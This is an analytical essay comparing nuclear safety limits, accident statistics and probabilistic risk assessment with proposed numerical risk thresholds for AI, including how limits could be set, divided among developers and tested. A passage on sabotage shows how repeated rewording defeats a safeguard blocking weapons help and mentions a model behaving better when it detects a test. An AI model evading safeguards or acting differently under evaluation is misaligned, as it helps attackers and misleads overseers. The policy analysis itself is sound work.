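The NRC has recently begun to give calculated risks more weight. In March 2026 it approved Part 53, an optional route to a licence on which applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and objectives for them. Campbell (2026) writes in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA is central to this route but largely complementary under the older rules. In July the NRC proposed further optional, risk-informed alternatives to its prescriptive requirements, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. An applicant may now have to defend a probability to get a licence, which is closer to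 a numerical standard than the commissioners would accept in 1990. But the NRC notes that the objectives are not a "real-time requirement" that an operator must continuously show it meets.

### What happens when a British plant exceeds a BSL

British law requires nuclear operators to hold a licence, to have an adequate safety case under the terms of the standard licence, and to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The risk framework is not law. According to the 2026 draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), it helps inspectors decide where to look and when to consider enforcement, but is not in itself a basis for recommending a particular action.

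ONR still expects every installation to meet the BSLs, and it calls a risk above them unacceptable. Take an invented case, an old waste store whose latest assessment puts the yearly risk of death for the most exposed person at 3 in 10,000, three times the BSL. The owner doesn't have to close it that day. Under the draft, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The owner explains the result, and inspectors concentrate on whether any further improvement is reasonably practicable. If better ventilation would halve the risk at a cost that is not grossly disproportionate, the owner must install it.
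2. If the owner can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term, the store may go on operating above the BSL.
3. Inspectors then ask for a longer-term plan to reduce the risk, within a period as short as is reasonably practicable.
4. If the owner cannot justify carrying on or has no such plan, ONR considers shutting the store, or prohibiting or restricting the work.

An "unacceptable" risk can therefore continue for years. This is justified at old nuclear sites because closing a building leaves the waste inside it. Making the waste safe may temporarily raise the risk, for example when workers break into an old containment, and a ban on all work above the BSL could leave the hazard in place indefinitely. But the temporary period may never end, and ONR warns inspectors to be cautious when an operator repeatedly extends a period of heightened risk because it has not finished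 the work. This argument for tolerating risk above a threshold mostly does not apply to AI, because a developer that withholds a new model leaves no comparable hazard in place.

### Limits that are law

Limits on radiation doses in normal operation are legally binding, and in Britain the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 set them. If a worker receives 25 mSv in a year, above the limit of 20 mSv, the employer has normally broken the law, however valuable the work was. If the limit were only a basic safety level (BSL), the employer could argue that reducing the dose further was not practicable.

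Much of the difference is that people can measure doses. A worker wears a badge that records radiation, and an inspector can read it. No instrument shows whether a plant's core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 per year, and a plant could run for its whole life at either rate without an accident.

A binding dose limit does not mark the point where harm begins. When the NRC proposed rewriting its radiation rules in July 2026, it considered relying entirely on go/no-go dose limits but decided against it because the evidence does not support any dose below which radiation is categorically safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It considers its existing dose limits sufficient for adequate protection. However, it wants to replace the principle that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart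 of ALARP, with what it calls a less subjective, graded approach to managing doses below the limits. If it goes ahead, the choice of limit will probably matter more, because operators will have less of an open-ended duty to stay far below it.

### Working with estimates that may be wrong

Severe accidents are so rare that analysts have to calculate their frequency by combining separate estimates. In 1986 the NRC listed several things that were poorly understood, including how a core melts, how radioactive material escapes from the fuel and what loads a containment would have to bear. The advisory committee added a year later that any such analysis is inevitably incomplete. In 1990 the commissioners agreed that good human performance in operating a plant was vital to safety, but that nobody could quantify it the way they quantified equipment failures.

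The NRC's policy is to compare mean estimates with its goals. Suppose analysts think it 90 percent likely that a plant's core damage frequency is 1 in 1,000,000, and 10 percent likely that it is 1 in 10,000 because they have misjudged a pump. The mean is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0000109,

or about 1 in 92,000, eleven times the more likely value. Using the mean counts the analysts' doubts about the pump against the plant. It can't count a problem that never occurred to them, and the NRC acknowledged that using means did not remove the need to understand the uncertainties.

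Engineers also leave margins, for instance by assuming that steel is weaker than tests suggest. In its draft, ONR asks for enough conservatism to offset the uncertainties in a safety case. For comparison with the BSLs, however, it asks for realistic estimates where practicable, because the tolerability bands came from real industrial data. Overstatements from cautious assumptions also multiply. If an analyst overstates the risk threefold at each of five steps, the result is 243 times too high, and the regulator can no longer tell whether a high figure reflects a dangerous plant or cautious assumptions.

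The main protection against unnoticed errors is defence in depth, which means having several barriers that are as independent of each other as possible. ONR's draft describes five levels. The first is a sound design that prevents faults, and the second is equipment that detects and controls abnormal conditions. The third is safety systems that stop a fault from becoming an accident, the fourth is measures that limit a severe accident, and the fifth is emergency services that protect people if radioactive material escapes.

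Two invented plants show why regulators don't look only at the final probability of a release. The first has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year and no working containment. The second has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, but its containment holds nine times out of ten. Both have a calculated release frequency of 1 in 100,000. If the analysts overlooked a fault that would damage the fuel in either plant once in 1,000 years, the first plant would really have a release about once in 1,000 years and the second about once in 9,000, provided the fault didn't weaken its containment. The American objectives for core damage and containment are separate, so a plant can't use excellent performance on one to make up for poor performance on the other.

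Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is still useful alongside the deterministic rules because it covers more kinds of accident than a fixed list and shows which of them matter most. Its comparisons are more trustworthy than its totals. If an analyst's mistake about the weather doubles the estimated deaths both with and without a new pump, the estimated percentage reduction in risk from the pump stays the same.

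### How reliable the estimates have been

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 was the first full attempt at such estimates. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In their summary, they compared the risk of death from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. Critics objected that the comparison left out cancer deaths years after an accident, which could far outnumber the early deaths.

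The NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the general method but could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also concluded that the study's team had greatly understated the margins of error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

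Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and leaked cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk of a core melt. The accident supported their method as a way of finding weak points, but a single event could not confirm their estimate of how often cores would melt.

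The NRC published a much more careful study, NUREG-1150, in early 1991. It covered five plants, used panels of experts where data were lacking, and reported ranges as well as averages. For core damage caused by faults inside the Surry plant in Virginia, the 90 percent range ran from about 1 in 150,000 to about 1 in 8,000 per reactor-year. For earthquakes, the study used two sets of expert estimates of how often strong shaking occurs. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, one set gave an average core damage frequency of about 1 in 13,000 per reactor-year and the other about 1 in 320,000. If the law had limited core damage from earthquakes to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the plant would have passed or failed depending on which set the NRC used. By 1995 the NRC regarded the study as a turning point that had greatly improved its methods for assessing containments. But these ranges also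 show why the commissioners had been reluctant to write such numbers into licences.

Estimates can also be badly wrong when one event disables several barriers. Suppose each of two backup generators fails one time in 100 when the plant loses its outside power. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if one power loss in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both, both fail about one time in 900. In 2011, a tsunami flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted.

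### What the accident record can test

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. The usual list of core melts in that time has five reactors on it: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. Counting reactors gives

5 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

The three Fukushima reactors failed because of the same tsunami, however, so for many purposes it is better to count accidents:

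3 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700.

The rate is higher if one includes less severe accidents, such as the partial melt at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 and the fuel melting at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. With six accidents, it would be about 1 in 3,300.

All of these rates are higher than the American objective of 1 in 10,000, but the record doesn't prove that the world's reactors missed it. A fleet that exactly met the objective would average two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and would have three or more by chance about 32 percent of the time. The record fits lower rates much less well. At 1 in 100,000, which the American industry chose around 1990 as a design goal for new reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 900. Chernobyl and Fukushima also released large amounts of radioactive material, so the observed rate of large releases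 is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the NRC's guideline of 1 in 1,000,000.

Many engineers object that these calculations combine very different reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that could become unstable at low power and lacked a full Western-style containment, and Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis. Regulators and operators also made changes after each accident, so an average over 60 years may overstate the risk of a plant running today. Counting only American plants leaves one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, a range too wide to show whether the plants meet the objective.

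The objection is partly right, because risk differs from plant to plant. But people usually decide to exclude an accident after learning what caused it. Every accident involves some local feature that other plants lack, so an analyst who excludes accidents for that reason will exclude them all and get a rate of zero. The pooled figure is better evidence of how often the whole industry, including its regulators, overlooks something, while the narrower figure is better evidence about a particular design if enough reactors of that design have run for long enough.

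To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that reactors meet the objective of 1 core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, one would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt. With about 440 reactors running, that would take nearly 70 years. Confirming a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 the same way would take about 6,800 years, so a regulator who wants to enforce that limit has to rely on calculation.

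### Why sabotage has no number

A plant's calculated accident frequency normally excludes deliberate attacks. The NRC left sabotage and theft out of its 1983 goals because it considered those risks unmeasurable, but said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low. In 2000 Travers noted that the goals still did not cover them. Sabotage also makes estimates for accidents inside the reactor less reliable. In its 1980 proposal, the advisory committee cited sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures as reasons it was hard to show with great confidence that a reactor's fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years.

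The risk of sabotage is harder to estimate than the risk of chance failure because an attacker chooses what to break. An analyst can estimate how often a valve sticks by counting past failures, and can assume that it won't stick more often when two pumps are under repair. A saboteur may wait until the pumps are under repair to attack. Separate backup systems greatly reduce the risk from chance failures, but they help less against somebody who knows where they all are. Publishing an estimate could even make it less accurate by showing attackers the easiest route.

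The same problem arises with AI models and malicious users. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 of every 100 differently worded requests for help with a weapon. Somebody who tries 300 wordings, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the working version with others. The safeguard's failure rate depends on who is attacking it and how long they keep trying, and an analyst can't learn either from a count of past failures alone.

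The nuclear safety goals are therefore no precedent for a numerical limit on AI risk that comes mainly from malicious users. For its security rules, the NRC defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's defences must be able to defeat, and it does not need to estimate how often such attackers will appear. An AI regulator could similarly require a model's safeguards to hold against a team with a stated level of skill and amount of time. Even if they did, the regulator would not know the yearly chance of a mass killing. Unintended harm looks closer to the accidents whose risks nuclear analysts calculate, although a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test would resemble a saboteur more than a mechanical fault.

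## Choosing the harm and the number for AI

A limit on AI risk would miss much of the danger if it left out malicious users, but including them means a government has to accept worse estimates than nuclear engineers work with. The government also has to decide which harms count, how severe they must be, whether the limit covers a model, a company or the whole industry, and whether it covers all the risk or only what AI adds. Then it has to choose a probability and divide it among developers. Any one of these decisions can make the limit stricter or looser by a factor of ten or more.

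### Arguments for and against a number

Koessler and colleagues give three more arguments for risk thresholds, besides the direct focus on harm and the protection against motivated reasoning. One is that a common unit helps a company spend its safety budget well. Suppose a company's rules on cyberattacks leave an average of 10 deaths a year, and its rules on biological weapons leave 1,000. Moving staff from the first problem to the second would probably save lives, but the company can see this only if it measures both in deaths. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would reveal the mismatch. A limit also requires the company to act on the estimate.

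Finally, they argue that a limit on risk leaves developers free to find better safeguards, whereas a law that requires a particular filter may be out of date within a year. But with a risk limit, the regulator has to check every company's risk estimate and may have to make its own.

Koessler and colleagues list four arguments against risk thresholds. The first two are that risk estimates are poor and that companies are tempted to estimate low. To counter that temptation, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent. Somebody who judges only one stage can't easily tell which answer would get the product approved. The third argument is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee every use and aren't responsible for all of them. They reply that the law already makes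 such distinctions, because causing a harm isn't always enough to make somebody liable. The fourth is that choosing an acceptable risk means deciding how much a life or a future generation is worth. Companies already make that decision without saying so whenever they release a model, so this seems a reason to start the discussion early.

The serious objection is that the risk is hard to estimate. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The experts agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 on average), and 32 percent were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical. In a public consultation alongside the survey, one participant wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".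 It is hard to set a limit on risk itself that outsiders can also verify. Respondents from companies were roughly neutral on using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues propose (−0.08 on average), while the others leaned towards it (0.70).

### Which harms count

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) of the University of California, Berkeley, cover eight kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, discrimination and mass unemployment. They argue that developers who look only at spectacular misuse neglect harms that models already cause and that build up slowly.

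That is a good reason to regulate those harms, but a poor one for putting them under the same numerical limit. A limit needs a unit, and Raman and colleagues point out that people may tolerate quite different risks depending on whether the unit is lives lost or quality of life. Deaths are the easiest unit to agree on, but they leave out a good deal. An attack that shut down a country's banks for a month might kill few people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A second limit, set in money, would cover such an attack better than converting between dollars and deaths. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed also disliked the idea of a single risk threshold for everything unacceptable, rating it −0.67 on average.

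The regulator then has to decide which deaths to attribute to the model. Koessler and colleagues start with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. That test would include many remote effects, so they suggest that a limit could cover only direct ones. It would then count deaths when a terrorist kills people with a model's help, but not when a worker loses a job to automation and later dies in poverty. They think limits on developers make most sense where a single event does enormous harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. They also think the limit may have to cover deaths anywhere in the world, because developers sell worldwide. The British nuclear regulator, by contrast, counts only deaths in the United Kingdom.

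### The severity cut-off

A single cut-off needs only one estimate, but it doesn't distinguish 60 deaths from 60 million. Raman and colleagues recommend a graded scale, with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, and mention a range of up to 10 million. A regulator could then set a lower permitted probability for each higher band, as the British regulator does for radiation doses. But a graded scale requires a separate estimate for each band, and the estimates get worse as the events get larger and rarer.

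A cut-off in money also ignores differences in wealth between countries. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford might be a catastrophe elsewhere. A $1 billion loss is a tenth of a year's output in a country with a $10 billion economy, but most people in a rich country would never notice it. A cut-off set as a share of the affected country's output would treat rich and poor countries more fairly.

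### Per model, per developer or per year

Aviation shows why a threshold's unit matters. Koessler and colleagues cite American guidance from 1988, under which a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. This limit applies to each possible failure separately, though people often take it for the permitted chance of a crash. Aviation regulators derived it from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them, or about 1 in 10 million flight-hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided that rate by 100.

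A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and only just met the limit for all 100 failures would have

50,000,000 × 100 × 0.000000001 = 5

such accidents a year. The famous one in a billion is thus compatible with several crashes a year, before counting those that pilots or weather cause.

An AI developer can apply a per-model limit before each release. But a company that releases twenty small updates instead of two large ones would get ten times the allowance, and the limit might not cover a model that the company uses only internally. A yearly limit per developer fixes both problems. The total risk to the public also depends on how many developers there are, so only a yearly limit for the whole industry can control it. However, no company can tell on its own whether the industry is meeting that limit.

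Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months, which fits the business year, but they add that a group might need several years to build a biological weapon. An attack in 2029 with the help of a model released in 2026 would fall outside a 12-month limit. The regulator could avoid this by counting all of a model's likely future harm toward the limit for the year of its release.

Yearly figures are also less reassuring for events that can happen only once, such as extinction. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1 percent over a century, and nobody could recover from extinction and learn from it, as a reactor industry can after an accident.

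### Total or marginal risk

Terrorists tried to make biological weapons before language models existed, so some of that risk would be present without AI. For harms like this, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the baseline. They would state the limit in absolute terms, because a percentage can mislead. Heart disease kills about nine million people a year and sharks kill fewer than ten, so a 5 percent rise in each would mean roughly 450,000 more deaths from heart disease and less than one more from sharks.

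Choosing the baseline is the hard part. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and each new model is allowed to add 1 in 100,000. If developers compare each model with the best one already available, 100 models that just meet the limit double the chance of an attack. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. They are especially worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer can't recall those copies the way it can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

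If developers compare every model with the world before AI, the slope disappears, but they can overstate how much risk a new model adds. Suppose a freely available model already gives terrorists all the help they can use. A second model with the same abilities would add almost no risk, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone, but the regulator would still attribute the full increase in risk to it.

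A fixed baseline still seems better for a catastrophic limit, because every developer can claim the exception for a second model, and it sounds reasonable each time. Koessler and colleagues think the problem would be worse if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, since each could then justify being reckless by saying the others will be. This problem does not arise for the risk of an AI system escaping human control. That risk did not exist before AI, so the marginal risk and the total risk are the same.

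### How regulators elsewhere chose their figures

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk. A regulator can look at the risks people already accept, such as driving, copy another industry's limit, or weigh costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied, and many of them use the same limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year on an individual's risk of death.

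There is no such agreement on large accidents. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million, which British officials used for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, which Swiss officials used for fixed installations and tunnels. The officials may not have been measuring quite the same thing, but a government that wants to copy other industries can find precedents for very different numbers.

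Countries also differ in how much extra weight they give to larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator divides the permitted probability by 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths. It allows accidents with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years.

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan of the International Center for Future Generations compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and find that governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk and leave companies to show that they meet it. This is broadly right, but they overstate the American nuclear requirement. They write that operators have to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. For existing plants, that figure is an objective rather than a licence condition.

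### Figures proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given the clearest number. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if we accept a nuclear meltdown once in ten million years, an acceptable yearly chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. The New World reports a version of his argument with a meltdown figure of one in a million and an extinction limit of 1 in 100 million, about the risk from an asteroid.

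Neither meltdown figure matches what regulators use. The American objective for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times looser than the figure in the interview, and the accident record is no better than that. If extinction must be 10 to 100 times rarer than a real meltdown limit, Russell's reasoning gives only 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. But the factor of 10 to 100 is far too small, because extinction would kill eight billion people and the meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. The first error makes his limit stricter and the second makes it looser, so his answer may be sensible even though the comparison doesn't support it.

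His multiples also depend on the period the estimates cover, which he leaves out. The interview includes estimates of the chance of catastrophe of 10 percent from Google's chief executive and 25 percent from Dario Amodei. If these were yearly chances, they would be at least 10 million times even the looser of his limits. Spread over 25 years, they come to about 0.4 and 1 percent a year, or 400,000 and a million times that limit, which is within the range he gives.

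The physicist Max Tegmark and three students want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it*, Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. He hopes that if several companies used a standard method, it would create political pressure for safety rules.

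Tegmark's proposal is to estimate the Compton constant, and it sets no maximum. One candidate for the maximum is Compton's own figure of one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, those odds meant an average of roughly 770 deaths for a single test. That is a lot to accept for an experiment, and Compton accepted it in wartime without asking the people at risk.

Many people want a number, but few have proposed one. Raman and colleagues base their thresholds on abilities and give no probabilities. One example is a model being substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and manuals to somebody planning a chemical, biological or nuclear attack. Raman and colleagues would like regulators to add likelihoods later, and their examples use the placeholder "increase of x percent". Russell likewise asks governments, in comments reported by NDTV, to set an acceptable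 level for each type of consequence.

### The nuclear numbers applied to AI

Neither nuclear regulator has suggested using its figures for AI, and the conversions here are simple arithmetic. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of the event. A yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 would therefore be exactly at the British basic safety level (BSL) for an individual, but ten times the British limit on societal risk, which is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with 100 or more deaths. The two limits rarely conflict this badly at a power station because few people live close to it, whereas AI may expose everybody.

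For the same reason, a limit on individual risk does little to prevent disasters that kill only part of humanity. Suppose AI could cause events that each kill a million random people. A limit of 1 in 1,000,000 on each person's yearly risk of death, which the British regulator treats as broadly acceptable, would still allow an average of 8,000 deaths a year worldwide, or one such event every 125 years. The BSL would allow four every five years.

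AI therefore needs a limit on societal risk, and the British figure has to be extended far beyond 100 deaths. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths (a slope of −1 on an F-N curve), an event with a million deaths may happen with a yearly chance of

0.00001 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000000001,

or 1 in a billion. If it falls a hundredfold each time, as in the Dutch rule (a slope of −2), the chance is 1 in 10 trillion. The table shows what the various rules would allow for an event that kills all eight billion people.

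| Rule applied to extinction | Permitted chance per year | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British BSL for an individual | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British BSL for 100 or more deaths, as it stands | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Lower British level for an individual | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| American objective for prompt death | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| British BSL for 100 deaths, extended at a slope of −1 | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |
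| British BSL for 100 deaths, extended at a slope of −2 | 1 in 640 billion billion | 0.00000000001 |

The American method allows a plant to add 0.1 percent to a risk that people already face, so the limit depends on which risk is used. The fourth row uses the risk of accidental death. If one instead uses the existing risk of extinction, with Russell's asteroid figure of 1 in 100 million, the permitted addition is 1 in 100 billion, which is 50,000 times stricter than the limit in the fourth row.

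Because of this spread, the nuclear rules don't give a single right limit for AI, but that may not matter much for today's decisions. In September, Christiano estimated a 4 percent chance of losing control over AI within a year. If only one such loss in a hundred ended in extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would still be 4 in 10,000, four times the loosest figure in the table. His estimate could be far too high, but a developer who shares it can't justify going ahead by arguing about slopes.

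### Whether the benefits justify a looser limit

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in choosing the number: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of reducing risk, and how to deal with uncertainty about these. The usual argument for letting AI developers take more risk than reactor operators is that AI has great benefits.

Shipping regulators have a formula for deriving an acceptable number of deaths from an industry's economic benefits. They took aviation as an acceptably safe industry, used its revenue as a measure of its benefits, and worked out how much benefit should accompany each death. Suppose, in round figures, that airlines earn $1 trillion in revenue a year and that 500 people die in crashes, which makes $2 billion per death. An AI industry with $200 billion in revenue could then cause an average of 100 deaths a year. If extinction were the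 only danger, the permitted chance of extinction would be 100 in 8 billion, or 1 in 80 million, a year. To justify a chance of 1 in 10,000, the industry would need revenue of $1,600 trillion a year, more than ten times the world's annual output.

Koessler and colleagues object that revenue leaves out much of what AI might contribute, such as scientific discoveries. On a simple count of deaths, saving a million lives a year through better medicine would balance a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 8,000, which is looser than anything in the table.

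This calculation compares AI now with no AI ever, but a developer could usually also wait. If a year's delay leads to a million deaths but lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the lower risk saves eight million lives on average. The argument for speed works only if waiting would hardly reduce the risk, perhaps because nobody would use the time for safety work or because a more careless competitor would get there first. Both reasons depend on choices that developers and governments can change.

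In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone aboard. Any sensible passenger would refuse. A defender of AI could fairly answer that five minutes is a trivial benefit, and that a family rushing a dying child to hospital might accept the risk. But the driver asks the passengers first, whereas AI developers do not ask people who never use AI, or who would gladly wait for its benefits, whether they accept the risk.

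Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues say that benefits should always count in setting a threshold, but accept that regulators may ignore them when applying it. The two positions are compatible. A government can consider benefits such as new medicines when it sets a limit of 1 in a million, then refuse to consider them for a company whose model has an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, because otherwise the limit would be negotiable.

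### Costs and uncertainty

Koessler and colleagues mention the ALARP duty as one way to account for the cost of safety. The duty becomes very demanding when everyone is at risk. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in a million prevents 8,000 deaths on average. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, and that value is multiplied by 10, the British starting factor for gross disproportion, a company would have to spend up to £160 billion. Taken literally, ALARP could bankrupt a developer over a reduction in risk that nobody could measure.

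Because the risk is uncertain, whoever sets a limit has to decide whether it is worse to stop a harmless model with a strict limit or let through a deadly one with a loose limit. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and irreversible. Raman and colleagues suggest, for example, setting the capability threshold for open-weight models about halfway to the level of a human expert. For some thresholds, they would also not count the developer's safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them.

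A limit also needs a rule for comparing it with an uncertain estimate. Analysts might put the yearly chance of an attack with 1,000 deaths at 1 in 200,000 on average, but be unable to rule out 1 in 20,000. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the model passes on the average and fails on the upper figure. Raman and colleagues would respond to such an overlap by testing a larger sample. That helps with questions testers can study directly, such as how many novices succeed at a laboratory task with a model's help, but not with how many people want to commit mass murder, because testers can't recruit those people for a study.

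Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can mean that people are very uncertain, while almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Uncertainty does not make the risk more acceptable. Somebody who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is certain to kill everyone and a 90 percent chance that it is perfectly safe should still put the overall risk at 10 percent. Passengers would not board a plane with that risk, even if the figure mostly reflected the engineers' uncertainty.

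### Whether extinction belongs on the same scale

Putting extinction at the far end of an F-N curve treats it as a very large accident. The advantage is consistency, because a regulator who worries about 1,000 deaths must then worry at least as much about eight billion.

Many philosophers think a count of deaths leaves out the main loss in human extinction. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Anyone who agrees will want the limit for extinction set below the line for ordinary disasters, but someone who cares only about people now alive won't. A regulator can't settle this by calculation. Choosing a steeper slope for the line would require the same judgment and make it harder to see, because it would appear only as an exponent.

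There is also a practical difficulty. A developer could never show that it met a limit of 1 in 8 trillion, because the chance of a mistake in its analysis would be much larger than that. Suppose the analysis gives a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is 1 chance in 10,000 that it rests on an error and that the true risk is 1 in 100. Then the overall risk is about

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Below some level, perhaps around 1 in a million, a stricter number no longer changes what a developer can prove.

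It seems best to use a graded scale for disasters that leave a functioning society behind, and to treat extinction separately. A limit on extinction risk, such as 1 in a million, would rule out current practice if its critics' estimates are right, but regulators can't use it to certify that a system is safe. Regulators who want more protection have to forbid particular acts, such as building a system that nobody can shut down.

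### Dividing the total among developers

If ten developers each just meet a risk limit, their combined risk is about ten times that limit. A government that wants to keep the whole industry at 1 in a million a year could therefore limit each of ten developers to 1 in 10 million a year. A developer that releases five models a year could then allow each model an average of 1 in 50 million.

Such a division needs a regulator, because no company has much reason to go first. In Fortune (2026), Russell says he believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If a single developer cut its risk to a tenth of its share, the industry's total would fall by only 9 percent.

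Equal shares are easy to understand and give a small company the same allowance as a large one. But a company could double its allowance by splitting into two legal entities, so the regulator would have to count companies under common ownership as one. Shares in proportion to computing power avoid that problem but give the largest allowances to the companies whose models are probably the most dangerous.

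A government could also let developers trade their shares, as factories in some countries trade permits to pollute. The companies that can reduce risk most cheaply would then make most of the reductions. This works for pollution because an instrument in the chimney measures what the factory emits. But a developer would be selling the difference between its allowance and its own estimate of the probability of harm, and the easiest way to have more to sell would be to lower that estimate without reducing the risk.

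New companies complicate all of these schemes. When an eleventh developer appears, the government can cut everyone else's share from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 11 million, or let the total rise by a tenth. Established companies will oppose a smaller share, and they may have models in use that no longer comply. Raising the total is much easier to agree to, but after enough new entrants the limit would no longer restrict the industry's total risk. A government could avoid both problems by holding back part of the total from the start. With a fifth in reserve, ten developers would begin with 1 in 12.5 million each, leaving room for two or three more.

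## Testing whether an AI system is under the limit

A developer whose share of the total is 1 in 12.5 million a year has to work out whether its models stay within that share, and a regulator has to be able to check the answer. No instrument measures this risk, so they need a risk model, which is a calculation of how an AI system could lead to harm and how likely that is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out each chain of events from a hazard, such as a dangerous ability, to a harm, such as deaths. Risk estimation gives each chain a likelihood and a severity. Without scenario building, an analyst may overlook whole chains, and decision-makers need the estimates to know which chains matter most.

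The full procedure has six steps:

1. List the scenarios that could lead to the harm the limit covers.
2. Estimate the probability of every step in each scenario, with the AI system and without it.
3. Multiply the steps to get each scenario's yearly probability, and add the scenarios together.
4. Work out how far the total could be wrong.
5. Subtract the harm that safeguards prevent. What remains is the residual risk.
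6. Compare the residual risk with the limit, using the same harm, period and baseline.

### A worked example

Suppose a limit allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more. The other figures are invented too. Twenty groups a year attempt such an attack, and a successful one kills about 5,000 people. Without the model, each group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With the model's full help, the chance is 11 in 100,000. The model therefore adds 10 in 100,000, or 0.0001, for each group that gets its help. If all twenty do, the added yearly chance is

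20 × 0.0001 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. But nobody knows exactly how many groups there are. If the true number could be anywhere from 5 to 50, the added chance lies between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. Even the low end is five times the limit, so the developer can't release the model without safeguards.

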